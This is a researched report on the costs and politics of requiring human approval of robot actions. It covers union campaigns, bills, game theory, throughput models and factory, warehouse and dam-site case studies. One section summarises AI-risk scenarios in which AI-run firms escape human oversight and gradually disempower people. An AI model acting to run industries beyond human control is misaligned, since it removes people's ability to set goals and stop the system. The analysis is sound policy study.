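Or's remedy is to check the movement against every situation the sensors cannot rule out, and authorize it only if it is safe in all of them. Poor visibility then reduces output rather than safety. NVIDIA's design includes software that detects blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike those in the training data. If it finds a problem, the robot goes back to relying on its onboard safety functions.

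The same NVIDIA design uses AI to turn those functions off. Driverless forklifts often crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their onboard sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. NVIDIA's system turns off the onboard safety functions while external cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and nobody is in the loading area. It turns the functions back on as soon as someone enters. The company says this improves throughput and safety, and the certification firm TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But while the onboard functions are off, people's protection depends on AI recognizing them, the arrangement EHS Today warns against.

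A remote approver would not solve the sensor problem, because that person also sees the site through cameras. Someone on site might hear a shout or smell leaking gas, which a distance sensor cannot detect. But that person may have trouble stopping the machine. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* notes that an emergency button may be out of reach, or on a moving vehicle that nobody can approach. The safety equipment maker IDEC has responded with a stop system that also uses cameras, laser scanners and sound. The system still requires a manual reset before the machine can restart.

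## The case for keeping human approval and requiring it of everyone

Unions and worker-safety advocates argue that a person on site sees what sensors miss, that someone must be accountable for accidents, and that workers should have a say over the machines that move around them. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI add that a firm may be unable to keep human approval on its own, because rivals that drop it will undercut the firm. They conclude that human approval would last only if every firm were required to keep it.

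Unions mostly want a person who can intervene, or a veto over bringing in robots at all, and the researchers write about human involvement in general. Neither group focuses on human approval of each robot movement.

### A trained person on the spot

The largest American campaign for human operators concerns road vehicles. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, wants a person in every heavy autonomous truck. In AJOT's *Teamsters, California Labor Federation, Lawmakers Announce New Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, Aaron Issacs, a member of the union's Local 315, argues that road incidents "require a trained human operator to respond appropriately", for example by getting people out of the way of traffic.

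This argument applies even if the software drives well, because a load can still shift or a bystander can collapse, and then someone has to act. On a building site, a worker who sees a trench wall crack can stop the excavator and warn the crew in the trench, whereas a safety monitor can only halt the machine. The argument is strong wherever machines work among a changing group of people, but weak for a fenced welding cell, where nobody is near the arm during production.

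Colorado's legislature passed a human-operator requirement in 2025 and again in 2026, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed both bills. The second would have required a licensed commercial driver to be aboard any commercial vehicle during automated driving, monitor the driving and intervene when necessary, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). If the vehicle carried hazardous materials, the driver had to sit in the driver's seat. Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025) reports that the Teamsters defended the first bill as protecting drivers' jobs as well as road safety. Polis said the second would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation", according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026).

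Other states have considered similar rules. A Massachusetts bill would require every autonomous vehicle to have a human operator who could monitor it and intervene (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). A California bill on delivery vehicles passed the State Assembly by 57 votes to 7 (Parker, *July 15, 2025*, 2025). Unions have had more success at stopping bills they oppose. By May 2026, labour groups had blocked proposals favourable to driverless-vehicle developers in at least eight states that year (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026).

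Opponents reply that requiring a human operator can make people less safe if it keeps a safer automated driver off the road. Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* cites a study by the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's system than for human drivers. Waymo's cars are much lighter than freight trucks and do different work from excavators, so the figure is weak evidence about either. Still, it means that supporters of such rules need evidence, for each type of machine, that a human operator improves safety.

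The Colorado and Massachusetts bills would require a person to watch the vehicle and be able to step in, but a firm could comply without having anyone approve the vehicle's maneuvers in advance. The bills would not cover a factory arm or an excavator that stays on its site.

### Someone who answers for the result

Officials in San Mateo County, California, have discussed permits for humanoid robots. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council told KQED that using these robots in restaurants, factories or stores raises questions about "who is accountable when something goes wrong". Having a named approver partly answers this, because investigators know whom to question and a manager who has to sign for a task has a reason to look at it first.

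But the blame may fall on the wrong person. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who is held responsible when a system fails. An approver might have five seconds to judge each movement and an employer who counts approvals per hour. If the robot arm crushes a colleague's hand, the log will show that the approver pressed "yes", but it may not show that the approver would have been fired for refusing too often.

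Khan finds that American laws and bills requiring a "human in the loop" give people very different powers. The weaker ones require only that a person be involved somehow, and a cursory glance may be enough. Stronger bills let workers reject, modify or override what the software proposes. A 2026 California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

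These provisions suggest that a right to approve robots' actions should give the approver the authority to refuse, enough time to decide, and protection from being penalized for refusing or blamed for a danger they had no means of seeing. If a law required only a signature, the firm could use the approver as a scapegoat, and workers would gain very little. So far, though, most of this legislation deals with healthcare, education, public services and similar work. SB 947, which the California State Senate approved by 28 votes to 10, would require human oversight when software helps to discipline or fire a worker, but it would not restrict robots that work beside people.

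### Consent at Hyundai

The union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea has made the clearest demand for a say over robots. Hyundai's parent group, which controls Boston Dynamics, plans to put about 25,000 of that company's Atlas humanoids on Hyundai and Kia production lines around the world, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The first will go to a plant in Georgia in 2028.

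On 22 January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union warned that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites" without an agreement between union and management, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). Its reasons were mostly economic. The union pointed out that three workers earning 100 million won a year each cost 300 million, while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. The Asia Business Daily (2026) puts the estimated price of an Atlas robot at about 200 million won, and The Korea Times gives an upper estimate of 14 million won a year for maintenance. If one robot replaced one such worker, it would pay for itself in about two years and four months, after maintenance. Earlier that month, Jang Jaehoon, Hyundai Motor Group's vice chairman, had responded to worries about job losses by saying that the robots would do dangerous and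 repetitive jobs and create new kinds of work.

More than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted in June to strike, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, describes the strike that followed as a strike against Atlas and quotes the union as saying that the robot "cannot take a single step onto the production line" without workers' prior consent. But Hyundai denied that the strike was connected to the robots and said that the workers' demands were about pay and conditions, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не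 связано с бастующими рабочими*. Robots were probably one of several causes, and money may well have been a bigger one.

The strikes stopped production lines for 120 hours and reduced output by an estimated 55,200 vehicles, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The settlement, which 61.55% of voters accepted in August, gave the union much less than it had demanded in January. Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technologies and to hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. Reports of the deal mention no right to refuse robots. Hyundai said the union shared its view that robotics is essential to the company's "future competitiveness and survival", according to IANS's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026).

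The union was asking for a veto over whether the robots enter service, despite the phrase about a single step. One such decision could cover thousands of machines for years without adding to cycle time. But the union negotiates for workers in South Korea, and the first robots are going to Georgia. The union complained that Hyundai planned to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. A veto in one country might therefore affect where the cars are made more than whether the robots are used.

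### Why one firm may not hold out alone

A firm that keeps human approval voluntarily has a similar problem, because its customers can switch to a cheaper rival. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep approval. The invented numbers below represent how well each firm does overall, counting profits, accidents and whatever else its owners care about.

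| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops approval | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Dropping approval raises A's result from 3 to 4 if B keeps it, and from 1 to 2 if B also drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept it. A promise between them would not help much, since each would gain by breaking it.

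A rule with a penalty can change this. Dropping approval is worth 1 to each firm in either case, so any expected penalty above 1 makes dropping it a bad choice. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 5. The 2026 Colorado bill set a fine of $1,000 for a first offence and doubled it for each further offence. A large haulier could ignore the first few fines, but the tenth would have cost $512,000.

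The rule also has to apply everywhere that competing firms operate. This creates some tension with the union campaign, because the Teamsters want local communities to be able to set their own rules for autonomous vehicles. Local control may suit a delivery route, which has to stay in town, but a factory can move somewhere with looser rules.

The dilemma assumes that both firms are worse off when neither keeps approval. If approval only added cost and prevented no accidents or bad welds, two firms without it might get 3.5 each. Both would gladly drop it, their customers would pay less, and a rule would only preserve waste. The dilemma therefore cannot establish that approval is worth keeping, though it does explain why firms might abandon it even if it is.

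The firms' payoffs may also omit harm to workers. Suppose again that both firms get 3.5 without approval, but that their workers suffer more injuries and the firms do not fully pay for them. The workers still have a good argument for a rule, even though the firms face no dilemma. The unions' argument is closer to this one, so it would hold even if competition turned out to be mild.

Firms also compete year after year, which can help them cooperate. Suppose each of two firms keeps human approval as long as the other does, and drops it permanently after a breach. A firm that drops approval first gets 4 that year and 2 every year after, instead of 3 every year. With these numbers, keeping approval is the better choice if the firm values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other has kept approval, which is hard inside a rival's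 factory and harder with fifty rivals. Managers may not calculate this way, and past cases of safeguards being removed under pressure are better evidence of how they behave than any table of payoffs.

### How liability, insurance and customers could end the dilemma

A government can change the incentives without requiring approval. The table compares what a firm gets by keeping or dropping approval when something other than a requirement makes dropping it less attractive.

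| What changes | If the rival keeps approval | If the rival drops approval | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep 3, drop 4 | Keep 1, drop 2 | Both drop |
| Damages or higher premiums cost 1.5 without approval | Keep 3, drop 2.5 | Keep 1, drop 0.5 | Both keep |
| Customers pay 1.2 extra for approval | Keep 4.2, drop 4 | Keep 2.2, drop 2 | Both keep |
| Customers punish only a firm that drops approval alone | Keep 3, drop 2.5 | Keep 1, drop 2 | Both keep or both drop |

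Liability gives a firm a reason to keep human approval if courts make it pay for injuries that approval would have prevented. The injured person has to prove that approval would have prevented the injury, and the firm has to stay solvent long enough to pay. In most US states, injured employees receive workers' compensation and generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. They may still be able to sue the robot's manufacturer, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build in an approval step or at least recommend one in the manual.

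An insurer can act before anyone is hurt by charging more to cover robots that run without approval. It would have to verify which firms use approvers, and it would offer them a discount only if approval reduced claims. If industrial robots came to have a claims record like that of Waymo's cars, which have had fewer claims than human-driven ones, insurers would encourage firms to remove approval.

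Customers are probably better at protecting product quality than at protecting workers. A car maker that buys brake parts may insist that a person approve each new production plan, since a bad batch could lead to a recall. The car maker is less likely to notice an injury at a supplier's plant.

In the last row, the outcome depends on where the industry starts. If both firms keep approval, neither wants to be the first to drop it. If both have already dropped it, neither will bring it back alone, because that would reduce its result from 2 to 1. A voluntary industry standard might be enough to preserve approval here without fines, but firms would need to adopt it before they drop approval.

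### Robot factories run by AI

AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), which describes a "production web" of companies whose software makes most business decisions. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff so well that it eventually replaces managers up to the chief executive. The more automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they win business. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, until together they need nothing from the human economy. They keep growing and use up resources that people need to survive, which can happen without anyone intending it. A company that slowed down to consult people would lose its place to another, so reforming one company would change little.

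*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI seizes power. Hyundai's union, for example, could bargain over robots because the company lost output of 55,200 vehicles in a strike. Workers at a plant that could run without them would not have had that power. A human approver keeps some of it, but only as long as the plant actually stops when the approver refuses.

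Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar put numbers on the physical side in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and might raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, in factories that need no people.
3. Very small machines take over production, and the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

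The second stage would start more slowly. In their simplest estimate, a $100,000 robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it is twice as productive as an average worker and works three times as many hours. It therefore produces $240,000 of value a year and pays for itself in about five months. After allowing for the expense of building new factories quickly, and for cheap AI labour, they estimate that the number of robots would double in roughly a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

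Davidson and Hadshar do not discuss approval of robot movements, but they acknowledge that "human bottlenecks" could slow the process. Based on their figures, if robots could work only during one shift, while approvers were present, the annual value would fall to $80,000 and the simple payback time would rise from five months to 15. Hiring approvers for the other two shifts would recover the lost hours but add the cost of their wages. Either way, a firm or country that did without approvers would grow faster, and Davidson and Hadshar think a country with a large enough lead could gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

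Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, gives a more concrete account in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025. He expects the owners of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) to buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots use similar components. AI in a data centre would steer the robots' arms as they welded and assembled. The United States and China would each fear the other doing this first.

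At that point the two firms in the example have become two countries, and no regulator stands above them. Kokotajlo therefore wants an international agreement that each side can verify without trusting the other. He proposes tracking AI chips, and eventually checking whether they are training new models or only running existing ones. Approval in factories would be much harder to verify, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell from outside whether anyone at a factory really looks before pressing the button. Another obstacle could be political. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

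None of these scenarios describes the robots that factories and builders use now. Today's welding arms cannot design their successors, and Bedrock's excavator does not decide which company to trade with. Current machines can still create the dilemma between firms and raise the unions' concerns about injuries, blame and jobs. The claim that dropping approval could lead to human disempowerment or extinction depends on AI becoming able to run whole industries, and on people failing to regulate it as it develops.

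The scenarios also give little support for requiring human approval of each robot movement. Both Forethought and Kokotajlo describe an early period in which AI tells human workers what to do, in Kokotajlo's version through their phones. People would then carry out every movement themselves and still not be in charge. These researchers want to preserve the human ability to set the goals and stop the system, which depends much more on who approves plans, purchases and new factories than on who approves individual movements.

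### Approval for irreversible steps only

A firm could keep human approval for steps that nobody can undo and let the machine do the rest on its own. On a building site, a person would approve a concrete pour, a cut through a structural beam or a dig beside a gas main, but not each scoop of soil in an open field. In a factory, a person might approve the first part of a new design and any step that could ruin an expensive workpiece.

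Some laws and bills already require human control of particular tasks. European machinery law requires an operator to keep a hand on the control during a lift that could cause a collision, and Colorado's bill set stricter rules for hazardous cargo. Khan describes bills that list tasks a machine may not take over, such as an Illinois proposal that reserves patient assessment and triage for nurses.

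Requiring approval for only some steps would also weaken the dilemma. If approval covered a tenth of the work, and the saving from dropping it shrank in proportion, each firm would gain 0.1 by dropping it instead of 1. A small fine or a modest insurance discount would then be enough to keep approval in place. Most of the benefit would remain if approval were still required for the steps that could do the most harm.

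It is hard to list which actions should need approval, because routine ones can cause harm. An excavator can cut an unmapped cable during an ordinary scoop, and the warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent was doing a routine job. Almost any movement near a person can cause an injury, and injuries are often irreversible, so selective approval cannot replace speed limits, separation distances and protective stops.

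It also fits one of the two arguments better than the other. The Hyundai union could accept it without giving up much, because replacing a workforce is hard to reverse once the workers and their skills are gone. For Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, the danger comes from many small changes, each of which a firm could reverse. A list that covered only concrete pours and gas mains would miss that danger. It would also have to include decisions such as opening a factory that no person can run, or dismissing the last people who know how to operate a line by hand.

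## How much output human approval costs

Whether firms would keep human approval if no rule required it depends partly on how much they would save by dropping it. The saving depends on how often a robot needs approval, how long each decision takes and how many robots one person can oversee.

### A model of one robot and one approver

Suppose a robot's cycle takes T seconds without approvals. If the robot stops n times per cycle and waits a seconds for each approval, the cycle grows to T + na seconds, and the share of output lost is na / (T + na). For example, six approvals of two seconds each lengthen a 30-second cycle to 42 seconds. The robot then finishes 86 cycles an hour instead of 120, a loss of 29%.

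The approver is busy for 12 of every 42 seconds, so one person can serve at most three robots (42 / 12 = 3.5, rounded down). The number of robots one person oversees is called the supervision ratio.

Two seconds is a short time to look at a proposed movement and judge it. Remote workers at Plus One Robotics take two to five seconds just to respond. At five seconds per approval, the cycle in the example would double to 60 seconds, and one person could serve only two robots.

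A firm could avoid the wait by having the person approve each movement while the robot was still making the previous one. The cycle would return to 30 seconds, but approval would still occupy the person for 12 of them, so one person could serve only two robots. The robot would also have to plan each movement before finishing the last, which is difficult for an excavator, whose next scoop depends on what the last one left.

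Supervision by exception reduces output much less. If a person steps in once every 100 cycles and takes 60 seconds, those cycles take 3,060 seconds instead of 3,000. The robot loses 2% of its output, and one person can serve about 50 robots. Both figures depend heavily on how often a person must step in. At one intervention every ten cycles, the loss rises to 17% and one person can serve at most six robots.

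### Why queues lower both limits

These limits assume that two robots never need the same person at once. In practice, requests overlap and some robots have to wait. The waits grow longer as the person gets closer to being fully occupied.

Engineers can estimate the waiting with a standard formula for machines that share one attendant. If the robots' running times and the handling times vary at random, the share of time in which the attendant is free is

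p₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N

where N is the number of robots and r is the average handling time divided by the average time a robot runs between requests. In the approval example, a robot moves for five seconds between two-second approvals, so r is 0.4. With three robots, the sum is 1 + 1.2 + 0.96 + 0.384 = 3.544. The approver is therefore free 28% of the time and busy 72% of it, which is enough to handle 0.36 approvals per second, or 0.12 per robot. At that rate a robot needs about 50 seconds to collect its six approvals and finish the cycle.

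| Arrangement | Robots per person | Average cycle | Output lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six approvals per cycle | 1 | 42 s | 29% |
| Six approvals per cycle | 2 | 45 s | 34% |
| Six approvals per cycle | 3 | 50 s | 40% |
| One intervention per 100 cycles | 1 | 30.6 s | 2% |
| One intervention per 100 cycles | 25 | 31.1 s | 4% |
| One intervention per 100 cycles | 50 | 33.5 s | 10% |

Three robots that shared one approver would together produce as much as 1.8 robots that needed no approval. Fifty robots under supervision by exception would produce as much as 45 that never needed help. A firm could shorten the queues for approval by staggering its robots or by having several approvers share a larger group, so that each request went to whoever was free.

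### A learned controller on a motor production line

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when a robot with learned controllers took over a soldering job at a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. They all work for Neuromeka, the robotics company that runs the factory.

The job is to insert three power cables into each motor's circuit board and solder them. Dedicated machines did much of the other work on the line, but people still did this step because the cables bend, the holes vary in position, and the gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The team used learned controllers to grasp the motor, insert the cables and bring the soldering iron to the joint. The robot followed taught movements for the rest, and a fixed program set the order of the steps. Each learned task needed less than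 20 minutes of real-world training data, although the project took more than a year.

Nobody approved the robot's movements. An operator came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts, remove finished motors and inspect them. The robot worked without a fence. When the sensors detected someone nearby, the arms slowed to 70% of normal speed or stopped, and they resumed by themselves once the person left.

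The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. An undisturbed cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Including slowdowns and pauses, the robot averaged 172 seconds per motor. A worker who takes the ten-minute break that Korean rules require after every 50 minutes averages 169 seconds, so the two were about equally productive at the soldering station.

The benefit came from freeing the operator from soldering. Previously, one person ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered the cables and inspected the motors one after another, which took 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, these jobs can overlap and the stage should take 160 to 176 seconds. The whole manufacturing process takes 3,197 seconds per motor, and Kim and colleagues estimate that this change would raise its throughput by 4.7 to 5.2%.

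This gain was calculated from the total time a motor spends at all the stages, and was not measured over weeks of production. On a line where all the stages run at once, the actual gain would depend on whether this stage had been holding up the others.

Requiring human approval could erase much of the gain. Approving one grasp, three insertions and three soldering movements per motor, at two seconds each, would add 14 seconds to the cycle and cut the robot's output by 8%. The loss is smaller than in the 30-second example because each movement takes longer. But dipping and inspection took the operator 156 seconds per motor before the change. If they still need that much attention, the operator has only about three seconds to spare in each cycle, and the factory would need a second person to do the approving. That person could approve only whole movements, because the controller makes small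 corrections during an insertion too quickly for anyone to approve each one.

### What the interventions and safety stops cost

Two of the 324 cable operations in the soldering run failed. The operator found the loose cables during inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds, which added 0.5% to production time.

That figure leaves out three stoppages, which Kim and colleagues also excluded from the 5 hours and 10 minutes. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables. Recovery took about 310 seconds for a jam and 16 seconds for missing cables. With these included, people spent about 436 seconds on interventions, or 2.3% of the longer run. They intervened five times, or once for every 22 motors, and two of those interventions were due to human mistakes.

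At that rate, one person could handle interventions for roughly 40 such cells, ignoring the time cells would spend waiting for help. Loading and inspection would keep the actual number much lower. Inspection is still necessary because the fault detector the team added after the run caught only 78% of soldering failures in later tests.

Automatic safety stops slowed production more than the interventions did. The researchers recorded sensor data while the robot made ten motors with people nearby, then replayed it under different safety rules. Their learned monitor added 9% to production time, while a conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table added 23%. The learned monitor is a research prototype without safety certification, so a factory that needs a certified system may see an increase closer to 23%. Kim and colleagues also say that push-button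 triggers and simple stop-and-go rules often interrupted the work and reduced throughput, but they give no separate figure for the buttons.

Better sensing could therefore raise this cell's output more than eliminating every human intervention would. Switching from the fixed-distance rule to the learned monitor would shorten production time by about 11%, several times the delay the interventions cause.

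### Remote help in warehouses

Plus One Robotics' warehouse robots need human help on about one pick in 66 and stop for five to ten seconds each time. If a pick takes five seconds, a robot runs for about 330 seconds between stops and loses 1.5 to 3% of its output. The company does not publish how many robots each person supervises, but at these rates one person could serve at most roughly 34 to 67 before requests began to queue. The real number is probably well below that, since the company could not promise an answer within five seconds if its workers were busy nearly all the time.

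The intervention rate in this example is higher than in the model, yet the supervision ratio is similar because each intervention is so short. Remote workers can correct more than 98% of the problems, and someone on site has to deal with the rest.

Plus One estimates that handling 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost about $15 million ($50 each) with local staff and $750,000 ($2.50 each) with remote workers. The company also says that 3.8 million remote interventions saved its customers nearly $5 million in 2023, or only about $1.30 per intervention. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless most of the 2023 interventions would have cost little to handle locally. Either way, the vendor's figures suggest that the helper's location affects the cost more than whether the robot requests help.

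### Operators and machines on Japanese dam sites

Naruse Dam in northern Japan has some of the highest published supervision ratios in construction. *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024) describes how the contractor Kajima runs 14 automated bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks there with three controllers, whom it calls IT pilots, or nearly five machines per person. The controllers work in shifts, day and night, about 400 km from the dam, according to Iwate Prefecture's *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ 2025年７月号* (2025). Kajima needed the same number of controllers when they worked at the dam.

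The trucks alone reached a higher ratio. One controller ran up to seven, which saved up to six workers compared with having people drive them, according to *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (石川, 高木 and colleagues, 2024). The trucks follow instructions from a management system that predicts where each will be and slows or stops any that might collide. Where routes cross, the truck that arrives later waits for the other to pass, and nobody needs to approve this. The machines can also stop for people and obstacles and restart by themselves, according to *A4CSEL*, a page from the firms building the dam (Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture).

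The trucks operated over a total of three and a half months, but they never hauled material for more than about four hours or carried more than 47 loads in a day. This is weaker evidence for a ratio of seven than a season of full shifts would be.

Having a human approve each stage of a truck's trip might have been practical at that pace. A truck drives under the loading chute, shifts back about 2 m so that the load forms two piles, reverses up to 600 m to the dumping point and unloads. These four steps would require 188 approvals for 47 loads, or one every 77 seconds over four hours. At five seconds each, the approvals would take up less than 7% of the controller's time and add 20 seconds to each load. Approving every steering correction would not be feasible.

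Approving the overall plan would reduce output even less. Kajima's scheduling software takes about ten minutes to plan 12 hours of work for about 30 machines, divided into some 1,500 tasks. A manager could spend half an hour reviewing the plan before the shift without delaying any machines. Approving all 1,500 tasks separately, at ten seconds each, would take one person a little over four hours.

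High ratios are harder to achieve on ordinary sites. At an earthworks project in Sendai, one person at the same remote control centre oversaw six machines, but only a bulldozer and a roller were automated. The other four were dump trucks with drivers, so running all six still took five people. The controller was an employee of the earthworks contractor who had received a short period of training from Kajima, whereas at the dam Kajima had used staff who had developed the system.

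Another Japanese contractor, Obayashi, was using robots to build a dam due to be finished in 2023. Global Construction Review reported that productivity had risen by only about 10%, partly because workers still monitored and guided some of the machines, as the project was a pilot. Obayashi hoped eventually to cut building time by 30%. This gives the industry case some support, but the company did not separate the effect of the monitoring from the other difficulties of a first attempt.

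Automated projects remain rare. Japan's land ministry had nine in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 41 that used remotely operated machines, according to MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026). The number of remote projects was up from 21 the year before. Many builders therefore pay for close human control of each machine, presumably because it keeps operators out of danger or lets them work from elsewhere.

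### Humanoid robots in factory trials

Most published results from humanoid trials come from the manufacturers or their customers. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot, Figure 02, placed three sheet-metal parts at a time on a fixture for other robots to weld. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

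BMW's process allowed 84 seconds per cycle, including 37 for the robot to load the parts. Figure AI aimed for more than 99% correct loads and no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so the accuracy target would allow about four bad loads. To meet both targets, the robot or the equipment around it would have to deal with any bad loads without human help.

The company's account does not give the number of interventions. Its totals average about 150 seconds of running time per set of three parts, well above the required 84. Stoppages might explain some of the difference, but so might slow early runs or time spent waiting for the rest of the line.

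If a person on this job had taken two seconds to approve each part while the robot was using its full 37 seconds, the cycle would have grown to 90 seconds and output would have fallen by about 7%. Approvals given while the welding robots were busy would not have reduced output.

BMW has since tested a Figure AI robot on another task, moving components from containers into trolleys. The company's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, said that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, doubts that humanoids are worth the money, since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

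Siemens tested a wheeled humanoid robot at its electronics plant in Erlangen, where it carried crates to a conveyor. Over two weeks it moved 60 crates an hour and worked for more than eight hours a day. The Next Web (2026) reported a success rate above 90%. If one attempt in ten failed and each failure needed a 60-second visit from a worker, the robot would lose 9% of its output and one worker could serve at most 11 robots. The robot would need fewer visits if it could retry by itself.

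Some Chinese trials have gone better, according to the companies quoted in People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). PIABOT Robotics' G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics manufacturer in eight hours without an error. By a common statistical rule of thumb, that result is still compatible with an error rate of about one in 760 tasks. Even that rate would allow one person to supervise a very large number of robots.

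On another line, G2 cut the time needed to tap holes in seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Requiring approval for each movement reduces output most in short cycles like this. Three two-second approvals would raise the robot's best time to 18.9 seconds, slower than the worker it replaced.

Approval would also lengthen a robot's payback time. Aitu, which makes garment-factory robots, estimates that its robot pays for itself in about 18 months. This example assumes that all the savings are wages and that the robot does the work of one person. If approvals cut its output by 29% and took a third of an approver's time, only 38% of the saving would remain, and the payback time would rise to almost four years.

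Aitu's robots still need people nearby for other reasons. They separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but only for one kind of product and fabric. The company's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says they cannot run a whole production flow without human involvement.

### Tesla's attempt to remove people

Tesla's experience in 2018 suggests that using fewer people does not always increase output. The company wanted to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week at its highly automated California factory but made less than half that number, according to *Tesla's problem*, an IMD article by Bettina Büchel and Dario Floreano. Elon Musk had wanted a factory that was not limited by human speed, but he concluded that "excessive automation was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated".

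Büchel and Floreano argue that small problems accumulate in a complex automated plant. For example, a part might arrive slightly out of position, the next machine cannot adjust, and a component ends up missing further down the line. A person would probably nudge the part into place and carry on.

In the model, such problems can add up quickly. If 40 stations run in a row with no parts stored between them, a stop at one halts them all. If each station needs one 60-second intervention per 100 cycles, the line loses an average of 24 seconds per cycle. A 30-second cycle becomes 54 seconds, and output falls by 44%, although each station on its own would lose only 2%. With fewer people around to respond, each stop would last longer.

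Tesla's difficulties are weak evidence about approval steps, because the company had replaced people who did the work, not people who approved a robot's movements. They are better evidence for keeping people available to handle exceptions. Musk's remark also does not show how much of the shortfall automation caused.

Robots have improved since then. The soldering robot in Pohang coped with bent cables and shifting holes, the kind of variation Büchel and Floreano thought machines handled badly. But the factory kept an operator nearby and automated only one more step of a line that already worked, whereas Tesla had tried to automate much of a new line at once.

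### Which approval points are expensive

The table compares the approval points for the same 30-second robot. The figures in its last column hold only if the person does nothing else and requests never overlap.

| Approval point | Assumed use | Output lost | Most robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each movement | Six 2-second approvals per cycle | 29% | 3 |
| Each short task | One 5-second approval per cycle | 14% | 7 |
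| A long job or plan | A 5-minute review before every 8 hours of work | 1% | 97 |
| Reset after a stop | A 15-second check after every 15 minutes of work | 2% | 61 |
| Exceptions | One 60-second intervention per 100 cycles | 2% | 51 |

Task approval can reduce output a lot or hardly at all, depending on the length of the task. If a person reviews tomorrow's plan while the robot is finishing today's, even the 1% loss disappears. Approving each movement also reduces output less when movements are slow. A two-second approval before a 10-minute crane lift would reduce output by 0.3%, but the same approval before a two-second grasp would halve it.

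A person who only monitors machines doesn't reduce output until they stop one. The firm still pays for that person's time, so the cost per machine depends on how many machines each person supervises. At Naruse Dam, three controllers supervise 14 machines, while a remotely driven excavator needs its own operator.

Approving the design before use does not reduce output during production, provided the design stays the same. If a learned controller changes every month, this approval could reduce output considerably. A factory that stopped the robot for one day of retesting after each update would lose about 5% of a 21-day working month, more than the combined loss from the resets and exceptions in the table.

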